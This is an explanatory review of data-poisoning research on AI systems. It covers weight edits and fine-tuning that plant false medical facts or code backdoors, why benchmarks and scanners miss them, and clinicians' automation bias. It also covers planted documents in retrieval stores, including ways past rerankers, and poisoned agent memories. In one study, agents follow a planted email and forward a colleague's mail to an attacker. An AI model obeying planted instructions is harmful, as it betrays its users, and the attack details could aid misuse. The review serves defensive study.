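Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used a more systematic version of this method. It relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. An internal pattern that represents a subject goes in, and a pattern that represents a fact about it comes out. If W is the grid of weights in such a layer, p the pattern for the subject and v the pattern for the true fact, then Wp = v. To replace v with a false fact v′, the attacker adds a correction to the grid. In its simplest form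 this is

W′ = W + (v′ − v)pᵀ/(pᵀp)

The altered grid turns p into v′. For any pattern that has nothing in common with p, the correction is zero, so the output stays the same. The edit doesn't affect unrelated subjects for much the same reason that records with z = 0 had no influence on b.

Han and colleagues changed 1.1% of a model's weights and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it actually lowers blood sugar. After each edit, the model was much more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. Its perplexity on general text did not change. Editing the weights worked better than fine-tuning on the same false statement and disturbed other answers less.

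The method worked less well when the researchers altered a version of Llama 3 using 1,048 false statements tied to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The model's answers changed on 36.0% of the questions. The researchers expect the false facts to carry over into models that other people fine-tune from the altered one, but they tested persistence only within a single conversation.

Fine-tuning is the less precise route, but it needs little expertise or money. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, described a test on an open-weight model in posts on X (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* that she first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when told to go back. Ten training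 examples were then enough to make it regularly produce code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The flaw also appeared in code for subjects the examples did not cover. The whole experiment took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars. Larger models were easier to change than small ones.

Antipov doesn't name the model or say how often the flaw appeared, so the test is better evidence of what an attack costs than of how reliably it works. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes a similar test in more detail. One person altered five open-weight models on a single graphics processor, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. Whenever the models edited the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they inserted a potentially malicious piece of code, but they behaved normally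 on every other task in the test.

All of these were demonstrations. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* reported no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But an attacker would have many places to hide one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Some have millions of downloads. If one were poisoned, finding that its weights differ from the original's wouldn't reveal it, because users already expect a difference.

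### Why a poisoned model passes benchmarks

Before adopting a model, a company usually looks at its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Like a developer's own tests, benchmarks miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contains its trigger. Testers can't realistically find the trigger by guessing, because it can be any phrase, a style of formatting or a date that hasn't arrived yet.

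A single false fact is nearly as hard to spot. If one question in a 1,000-question benchmark happens to be about the poisoned subject, a wrong answer to it lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. For a model that gets about 80% right, the random choice of test questions typically moves the score by more than one point, so nobody would notice the drop.

Attackers can also use the same public benchmarks to adjust a model until its scores look right before they release it. In their review of the research, Fendley and colleagues list performance on clean data among the standard measures of a successful attack.

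Poisoning too much of the data can make an attack easier to detect. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging Models*, poisoned a set of small chest X-rays by adding a bright square to some of them and changing their labels. With 1% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time, and the model's accuracy on normal images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for a clean model. With 10% poisoned, average accuracy fell to 75.6%, though it varied a lot between runs. A tester would have had a fair chance of noticing the 10% attack, but not the 1% attack, which worked almost as well.

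### What scanners catch and miss

Tamang mainly wanted to detect the poisoned images, using two established methods that examine the trained model's internal activity as it processes its own training data. Both assume that a poisoned image produces unusual activity even when its label looks normal. Clustering splits the images that share a label into two groups by this activity, and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. The spectral test ranks the images by how far their activity lies from the average, along the direction in which images with that label differ most. Tamang tried both methods on the X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with five runs for each setting.

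| Images | Share poisoned | How often the backdoor worked | Poisoned images caught by clustering | Spectral test score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
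| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

The detectors did very well on the X-rays, but in the last row clustering caught nothing and the spectral test was little better than chance. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's program flags a group only if it makes up no more than 35% of its class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of them moves 5,000 poisoned images into a class that already has 5,000 clean ones, making up half of it. With 5% poisoned, the poisoned images make up a third of the class, just under the limit.

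Raising the limit would cause more false alarms, because the method splits every class in two whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Even at 35%, the program wrongly flagged 1,731 photographs in one of the five runs on clean data and 1,499 in another. Tamang also combined the two detectors into one score, which helped in most settings but not in the last one, where neither detector was useful on its own.

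A larger problem is that these methods need the training data, but someone who downloads a language model normally gets only the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research towards a scanner for this situation. The scanner looks for signs that a trigger leaves in a model's behaviour. The trigger changes which parts of the input the model concentrates on and makes the output less varied. A backdoored model may also reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger itself.

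These signs should expose a model that always gives the same response to a strange phrase. A test for unusually uniform output is less likely to detect a slight preference for one company, because the model can express it in many different ways. The scanner also needs the model's weights, which customers who use a commercial model over the internet don't have.

Switching off a backdoor without first finding the trigger has proved difficult. Harabor and colleagues tried it on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights. They shifted the models' internal activity by a fixed amount in a direction that an earlier Anthropic experiment had used to detect backdoors, but this worked no better than shifting it in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can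 miss the damage these shifts do to a model's written answers, so a user might not notice it.

Another option is to have a language model do the checking. Lai and colleagues tried this with the backdoor that grew during reinforcement learning. Even after they repeatedly improved the instructions, only 4.5% of the alarms were correct, or about 21 false alarms for each real one. Standard guard models, which screen text for harmful content, did not flag the attack at all. They recommend watching how a model's behaviour changes during and after reinforcement learning, since the backdoor almost never worked before that stage.

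## How does an altered model lead to a wrong diagnosis, report or recommendation?

A wrong answer does harm only when a person or another program acts on it. The number of bad decisions therefore depends on how often a poisoned model gives wrong answers and how often its users accept them. Researchers have measured both rates in medicine, but in separate experiments.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

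In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues measured how often poisoned models give harmful medical answers. They used The Pile, a public text collection that developers often train language models on. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, an index of medical research, but a significant amount is from ordinary web pages.

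The researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile. The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to write false articles in the style of research papers. An article might recommend a procedure for a condition it doesn't help, or play down the procedure's risks. They generated 5,000 articles for each topic under attack and 150,000 in total, so they must have attacked ten topics in each field and left the other ten for comparison. Each batch of 50,000 articles cost less than 100 dollars.

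The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on about 31 billion tokens each. One model was clean, and in the other six the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The poisoned models produced more misinformation about the attacked topics. They also produced more harmful text about medical topics the researchers had not attacked, which the two-weight formula would not have predicted. This spillover makes an attack less precise and gives a tester more chances to notice it.

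To find out how little poison was enough, the researchers also trained models with 4 billion weights on about 105 billion tokens. The smallest amount that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the tokens. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that this took 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost five dollars to generate and raised harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers were wrong at this level of poisoning. The 4.8% is probably in percentage points, which would mean the clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time. A relative rise of 4.8% would be only a third of a percentage point, too small to detect in the hundreds of passages the researchers reviewed.

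Reviewers read and judged passages that the models had written by continuing short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety" or "may cause". None of the models had the later training that produces an assistant, so the 7% figure applies to raw models finishing sentences. An assistant answering a doctor's question could do better or worse, and commercial models are far larger than the ones tested.

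On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones. These benchmarks use multiple-choice exam questions or ask for "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a model can answer correctly and still write a harmful paragraph on the same subject. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that longer tasks, such as planning a patient's treatment in several steps, are more likely to expose a poisoned model's faulty reasoning. This is plausible if the tasks cover the poisoned subject.

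Alber and colleagues also tried three ways to repair poisoned models. They told the models to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave them relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. The first two were not a fair test, though, because nobody had trained the models to follow instructions or make good use of supplied text.

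### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The more successful defence checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, without changing the model. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two things by a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. This one held 416,302 facts about 21,706 medical concepts, which a program had extracted from PubMed.

The check starts with GPT-4, which breaks the answer into claims of the same form. A smaller model then matches the terms in each claim to the closest terms in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the matched claim, the program marks it as false. The program reverses this verdict for negative claims. For example, it accepts the claim that aspirin does not treat a stroke caused by bleeding, because the graph has no entry for aspirin treating one.

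The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, so about one alarm in five was false. But this proportion depends on how many of the test passages were harmful, and there were a lot of them. Let h be the harmful share. The check missed 0.081h, and its false alarms came to

0.919h × (0.197 / 0.803) ≈ 0.225h

It was wrong on 21.9% of passages overall, so

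0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219

which gives h ≈ 0.71. About 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the check must have flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the same check would catch about 64 of them and wrongly flag about 525 of the other 930. The results with manually extracted claims imply about 205 false alarms, but a person would have to read every answer. Doctors who see hundreds of false alarms will probably start to ignore them. The check may also miss dosing errors, such as the wrong advice in the example of the patient with weak kidneys, because the relationships that the researchers list include treatments, causes, side effects and contraindications, but not doses.

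### The warfarin experiment

The best-known experiment on poisoning a model that predicts drug doses is older and used much simpler models. The drug was warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding, too little allows clots to form, and the right dose varies widely between patients. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used a public dataset of 5,700 patients to train models that predict the weekly dose from a patient's genes, other medicines and personal details. The models were linear regressions, which work like the two-weight formula but with 167 features.

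The experiments used 1,400 of these records. An optimisation program searched for the false records that would increase the model's error the most, and the researchers added enough of them to make up 20% of the training data. With one type of regression, the predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for a tenth. For a patient who should take 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% would raise the dose to about 72 mg a week. With 8% of the data poisoned, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients.

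The paper's table shows that 93% was the smallest change among three-quarters of patients, so the average for that group was higher. The paper's introduction calls 93% the average, and Hershkovitz repeats this.

Hershkovitz lists the experiment among "real-world" poisoning cases but also calls it a research demonstration, which is the better description because Jagielski and colleagues trained the models themselves and no patient received a dose based on them. An attacker would rarely control a fifth of a clinic's records. This attack was also meant to make the model wrong about everyone, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed it. Doctors adjust warfarin after measuring how quickly the patient's blood clots, so they have a chance to correct a bad first dose. The researchers also developed a defence that repeatedly refits the model to the records it predicts best and discards the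 rest, which kept the error within 1% of the clean model's.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% false records to the warfarin data without knowing what kind of model would learn from them. A single contributor could plausibly carry out this attack, since the dataset had 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7% of it each on average. Across seven types of model, in the median case, the average error rose by 29% and the number of patients with a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%. One model hardly changed; it used Huber regression, an established method that limits the influence of records far from the rest.

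This too was a laboratory result, like most of the evidence in this area. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) collected success rates for attacks on many kinds of medical AI, all from controlled experiments.

### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the doctor rejects it, but people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Several recent trials have measured this by giving clinicians advice with deliberate errors. None used a poisoned model, but the results should be relevant because a doctor can't see where an error came from.

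*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

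In another experiment, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast scans. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. The residents then chose a biopsy, more imaging, an early follow-up or routine screening.

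Doctors sometimes make the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its suggestions. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran the AI in every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, the researchers counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error.

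| Participants | What the researchers counted | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians | Correct first diagnosis, over all six cases | 90.5% | 76.1% |
| 10 junior radiology residents | Correct next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 senior radiology residents | Correct next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| 13 family doctors | Diagnosis that matched the AI's error | 38.8% | 55.8% |

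The first row understates the effect because only half of the cases had wrong advice. If the physicians did as well as the comparison group on the other three, their accuracy on the cases with errors was about 62%:

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7

On that assumption, the wrong advice reduced their correct diagnoses by about 29 in every 100. The reduction was 32 for junior residents and only one or two for senior residents. Among the family doctors, 55.8% gave the AI's wrong diagnosis when they could see it, but 38.8% would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

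The senior residents' result is reassuring, but there were only ten of them, and an older experiment was less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A poisoned model that is reliable on every subject but one builds trust in the same way, over a much longer period.

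These rates could be higher or lower in a clinic. In the trials, a large share of the advice was wrong, which gave participants a reason to become suspicious, whereas a user of a poisoned model might see hundreds of good answers before a bad one. On the other hand, the trial doctors had no real patient, and no pharmacist or colleague to question their decision. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. That trial did not test wrong advice, but it suggests that doctors at work don't simply adopt the software's output.

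Explanations from the AI don't help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points. People also defer to the software more when its answer is harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An attacker would therefore benefit from choosing an obscure subject.

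Specific warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with a score. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it might miss false information that all the models had learned from the same public source.

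Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician or administrator approve any important action, such as a change to a patient's record, before the software carries it out. This should stop obvious errors and leaves a person responsible for the decision. But the reviewer is prone to the same automation bias as the doctors in the trials, which weakens the safeguard.

### Reports, loans and product recommendations

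An analyst who asks an AI system to summarise what is known about a foreign company or a border dispute faces a similar problem, but often has only other documents to check the answer against, whereas a doctor can order a blood test. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems rely on many of the same sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific databases. If an analyst checks a false claim against the page that the model learned it from, the two will agree, and the analyst will become more confident in the claim.

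A report can also spread the error further than a diagnosis can. Suppose an analyst includes one false sentence about who owns a shipping company. A manager reads only the summary, and two other departments quote the sentence in their own reports. Each reader has less reason to check the claim than the one before, because it now appears to come from a colleague.

The evidence is thinner for analysts than for doctors. The trials above involved only clinicians, so their percentages may not apply to intelligence or financial analysts. Hershkovitz identifies a research gap in how to manage analysts' confidence in unreliable AI, and recommends exercises to test how analysts behave when an AI's output is plausible but wrong.

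Lenders can let software set loan terms automatically, so there may be no person to catch an error. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked models that predicted interest rates, using 5,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. The attacks increased the models' error, but by less than on datasets where the clean model had been more accurate. The interest rates already fitted a straight-line formula badly, so the false records added less error. The experiment measured errors in predicted rates and did not follow any lending decisions. A borrower charged too much would have trouble noticing, since few people know what rate an unpoisoned model would have offered.

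Product recommendations are even harder to check, because there is often no single right answer. If an assistant suggests one decent brand of printer over another, the buyer gets a working printer and has no reason to complain. Experiments on planted preferences, including those of Graf and colleagues, measured what the models chose but did not track what shoppers bought, so the number of sales a poisoned model could shift is unknown. The favoured company could gain a lot even though the harm to each buyer would usually be small.

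### From a million consultations to 21 wrong decisions

A made-up example shows how these rates combine. Suppose doctors use a poisoned assistant in 1,000,000 consultations, and 0.1% of them are about the poisoned subject. The assistant answers 7% of those wrongly, and doctors act on 30% of the wrong answers.

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 consultations on the poisoned subject

1,000 × 0.07 = 70 wrong answers

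70 × 0.30 = 21 wrong decisions

The 7% is close to what Alber and colleagues found with the smallest amount of poison, and the 30% is in line with the results for the physicians and junior residents. But nobody has measured both in the same clinic, and the 0.1% is an assumption. The result depends heavily on how often doctors accept wrong answers. If they accepted only 17%, there would be 12 wrong decisions, and if the software acted without a doctor, there would be 70.

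Some of these errors would have happened without the attack. Suppose an unpoisoned assistant is right 98% of the time on every subject. It would still give 20 wrong answers in the 1,000 consultations on this subject. The attack therefore adds 50 wrong answers and 15 wrong decisions.

Over all million consultations, the clean assistant would give 20,000 wrong answers and the poisoned one 20,050. Its accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.995%, which anyone would round back to 98%. The number of errors in a million consultations typically varies by about 140 from chance alone:

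√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

An extra 50 would not stand out from this variation. The assistant could also do a lot of good overall. In the Spanish simulation, the doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. A hospital that saw a similar improvement would have good reason to keep the system.

The attack would be obvious if someone looked at the poisoned subject separately, since 70 errors in 1,000 is far more than 20. But that requires an expert to check every answer and sort the errors by subject. If a hospital group checked a random 1% of consultations, it would review 10,000 cases, and only about ten of them would concern the poisoned subject. There is nearly an even chance that all ten answers would be correct:

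0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

The doctors who made the 21 wrong decisions are unlikely to notice the problem either. If they work in different clinics, most of them will see only one such case.

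## Can an attacker poison an application without touching its model?

Yes, an attacker can do this if the application looks up stored information. A false document among those it searches, or a false entry in an assistant's memory of past conversations, can lead even a sound model to a wrong answer.

### How a planted document reaches the answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder converts every document in the store into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and scores each document against it, often by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

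score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q₁ to qₙ are the numbers for the question and d₁ to dₙ are those for the document. The system passes the highest-scoring documents, often five, to the model. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each of the top hundred or so documents to improve their order.

The retrieval score measures how similar a document is to the query, not whether it is true. As with training data, a large collection gives little protection, because a planted document competes only with documents on the same subject.

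*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identified two conditions for a successful attack. The system must retrieve the planted text, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts for each in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Part of each text matched the question, and the rest supported a false answer. The system gave the false answer 97% of the time, whether PaLM 2 or GPT-4 wrote the answers.

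Both conditions mattered. Texts that only repeated the question filled all five places but produced the false answer for just 3% of questions. Texts with only the false claim filled about half the places and produced the false answer for 69%.

The attack had an advantage because the researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five, which often left no room for legitimate texts. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the method as effective only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The attack also succeeded less often, on 52% to 72% of questions, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

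### Medical images and reports

Some medical systems retrieve past scans and the radiologists' reports on them. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, poisoned a store of these records with false reports, synthetic chest X-rays, and pairs whose image and report contradicted each other. They assumed an attacker could submit material through the store's regular updates.

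They measured the effect with the F1 score, which falls when a model raises false alarms or misses real findings. On one collection of chest X-rays, clean retrieval raised the score of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, from 58.0 to 79.0. The heaviest poisoning, which the paper labels 35%, lowered it to 51.4, which is worse than without retrieval. The same happened on a second collection, where the score was 88.4 without retrieval, 91.5 with clean retrieval and 74.9 with poisoned retrieval. At the 35% setting on the first collection, false reports alone did more damage than false images alone, with scores of 53.7 and 67.2 respectively.

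This attack was much cruder than planting five texts among millions. It made the system worse in general. Accuracy on the first collection fell from 86.7% to 71.2%, a drop that a hospital would probably notice if it retested the system after each update.

### Better ranking and better attacks

Rerankers are meant to improve answers, but they also defend fairly well against the older attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on 500 questions with Llama3-8B, a small open model. The attack worked on 72.6% of the questions without a reranker and 34.8% with one. Another attack's success rate fell from 85.8% to 3.0%.

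The researchers had trained the reranker only on unpoisoned documents. They also attached the question to every candidate document before reranking, so containing the question no longer gave a planted text an advantage. A reranker is better than an encoder at detecting when a question and the paragraph after it don't fit together.

They then designed an attack to get past the reranker. It used more coherent text and changed about 1% of the characters to raise the text's rank, and it succeeded on 72.2% of questions. The character changes require access to a reranker's weights, which is realistic because many rerankers are public. Without these changes, the attack succeeded on 63.0% of questions. A single planted document with the changes succeeded on 58.6%.

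The wording of the false claim also makes a large difference. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models by planting one document of at most 100 words per question. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, a document that only asserted the false answer worked 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the set of questions. One that named the right answer and called it a misconception worked 31% to 44% of the time, while one that called the right answer out of date worked 69% to 91% of the time.

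A capable model can check a supposed misconception against what it learned in training, but a supposed update is harder to check because retrieval exists partly to supply facts newer than the training data. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also reported high success rates from single documents describing a false change, though only on small models and reduced stores.

The figures for GPT-5.5 may be somewhat too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentioned it only to reject it would also count. When Zou and colleagues checked their GPT-4 results by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

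### Memory that lasts beyond a conversation

Many assistants and agents now save notes for later use. At the end of a session (one conversation or task), a program stores a summary, some facts or the whole exchange. In a later session, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. A false entry can then affect a task unrelated to the message it came from.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *AgentPoison* (2024). They planted records in an agent's memory that took effect when a request contained a trigger. The attack worked like a backdoor but left the model's weights unchanged. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra object that the attacker needed direct access to the memory, which outsiders rarely have.

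In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies. Some came from health and finance sites, and one came from a security vendor. All the companies were real businesses. Free tools make these buttons easy to add to a website.

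This is good evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memories, but not that they are succeeding. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Its story about a finance chief who spends millions on a recommended cloud provider is hypothetical.

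Torres and colleagues tested what a planted memory can do by sending false emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of agent, each running on four models. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on them about 60% of the time. But their memories covered only five simulated working days, so there were few other entries they could have retrieved instead.

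In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted entries for longer. They added one malicious instruction to something an agent read in its first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The researchers also had another model refine the instruction for each system, and in a further test they gave the agents a harmless history of about 48 conversations before the attack.

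| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original instruction | Later tasks affected, refined instruction | Later tasks affected after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from runs that mixed all four kinds of task, so part of the drop occurred because some planted instructions didn't suit the task. The rest probably comes from competition with harmless memories. A low rate can still add up over many tasks. With Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks after a long history, but it succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

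The results also depend heavily on how the memory is designed. Graphiti stored nearly every planted instruction but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks, because it searches for short facts rather than whole conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds more generally that saving and retrieving a lot of material makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

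### How it compares with poisoned training

| | Poisoned training data | Planted document | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | After a developer trains and releases a model, often months | As soon as the system has indexed the document and someone asks about it | Usually the next relevant session |
| Reach | Every product built on the model | Everyone who uses the store | Usually one person or one agent |
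| Removal | May require retraining | Delete the document and any copies | Delete the entry and any copies |
| Trail | Influence spread through the weights | The document, and a record of retrievals if the owner keeps one | The entry, and perhaps the email or link that delivered it |

How far a planted document spreads depends on where the store gets its material. A false page on the public web can enter many stores at once, which is how chatbots come to cite propaganda sites, whereas one in a company's files affects that company. Zou and colleagues also tested a store built from an entire Wikipedia snapshot, with 21 million passages, and their attack worked on 94% to 100% of questions. A false edit in such a snapshot could enter both training data and document stores.

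Planted documents and memories usually leave a clearer trail than poisoned training data, so it is easier to trace a wrong answer to its source. In the cases Microsoft found, the link contained the full instruction. But the search Microsoft recommends for finding these links covers at most 30 days of records, so a company that becomes suspicious in March may find no trace of a link that someone clicked in January.

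### Why a fast attack can do harm slowly

A planted document does nothing until somebody asks about its subject. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a hospital's assistant answers 300 questions a day and one question in 30,000 concerns a rare combination of medicines. An attacker plants a false document about that combination. The document could affect an answer within minutes, but on average the question comes up only once every 100 days:

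30,000 / 300 = 100

Suppose a poisoned application always answers a particular question wrongly, and the question comes up once every 100 days. If staff recognise one wrong answer in five, they will take an average of 500 days to notice the problem, and will have accepted four wrong answers on average by then. An attacker would choose a common question to get a quick result or a rare one to stay hidden.

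Planted memories can also take effect long after they are stored, though they often weaken as new entries accumulate. In runs of up to 60 sessions, the share of tasks affected fell over time in four of the five memory systems that *MemoryDojo* tested. In the fifth, Letta, which always keeps some information in the model's context, the share stayed at around 15%.

An application's wrong answers can also become part of its source material. Suppose an analyst's report repeats a false answer that came from a planted document, and a colleague adds the report to the company's document store. When someone else asks the same question, the application may retrieve both documents, which seem to confirm each other. If someone later deletes the planted document, the application can still retrieve the false claim from the report.

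Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a version of this in agents' memories. After an agent acted on a planted instruction, its record of that session could contain the instruction too. These later copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the cases where agents retrieved poisoned material, and in 37% to 63% with the refined instructions, depending on the memory system. None of these experiments measured how often this happens in a company's document store, where people decide what to add.

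Copies also make the attack stronger. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when more of the retrieved texts were planted. An attacker who can plant only one document may end up with several because users copy it.

### How well do defences work?

The most direct defence is to restrict the sources. An owner can limit who may add documents, accept material only from approved publishers, and record where each item came from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists these provenance controls as a first layer of defence, but none of the experiments described here measured how much they help, and *ToxicRAG* leaves testing them to future work. The controls should stop a stranger from adding a page to a hospital's files, but they won't stop an insider or a false edit on an approved site. A short list of sources also leaves more questions unanswered.

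Better measurements exist for defences that act after the false document is in the store. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five such defences, and the table shows how often a single false "update" still worked on one standard set of general-knowledge questions.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 82% |
| Reword the question before searching | 72% | 76% | 79% |
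| Filter out passages that seem inconsistent | 70% | 62% | 72% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical of the passages | 74% | 24% | 20% |
| Have the model compare the passages with its own knowledge | 51% | 66% | 4% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then take a vote | 16% | 15% | 20% |

Voting was the most consistent because a single false document can corrupt only one group, but it does much less against several. When Yang, Liang and colleagues planted five documents per question, the same voting method reduced their attack's success only from 72.2% to 69.2%, because the planted documents filled about four of the five places and won the vote. Voting also raised the time per question from about 2 seconds to 15, and it works less well on questions that require facts from several documents than on those that one document can answer.

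Agreement between documents is good evidence only if the documents are independent. If three reports repeat one planted page, a system that counts agreement will treat them as three separate sources. To avoid this, it would need a record of where each report got its information, which most document stores don't keep.

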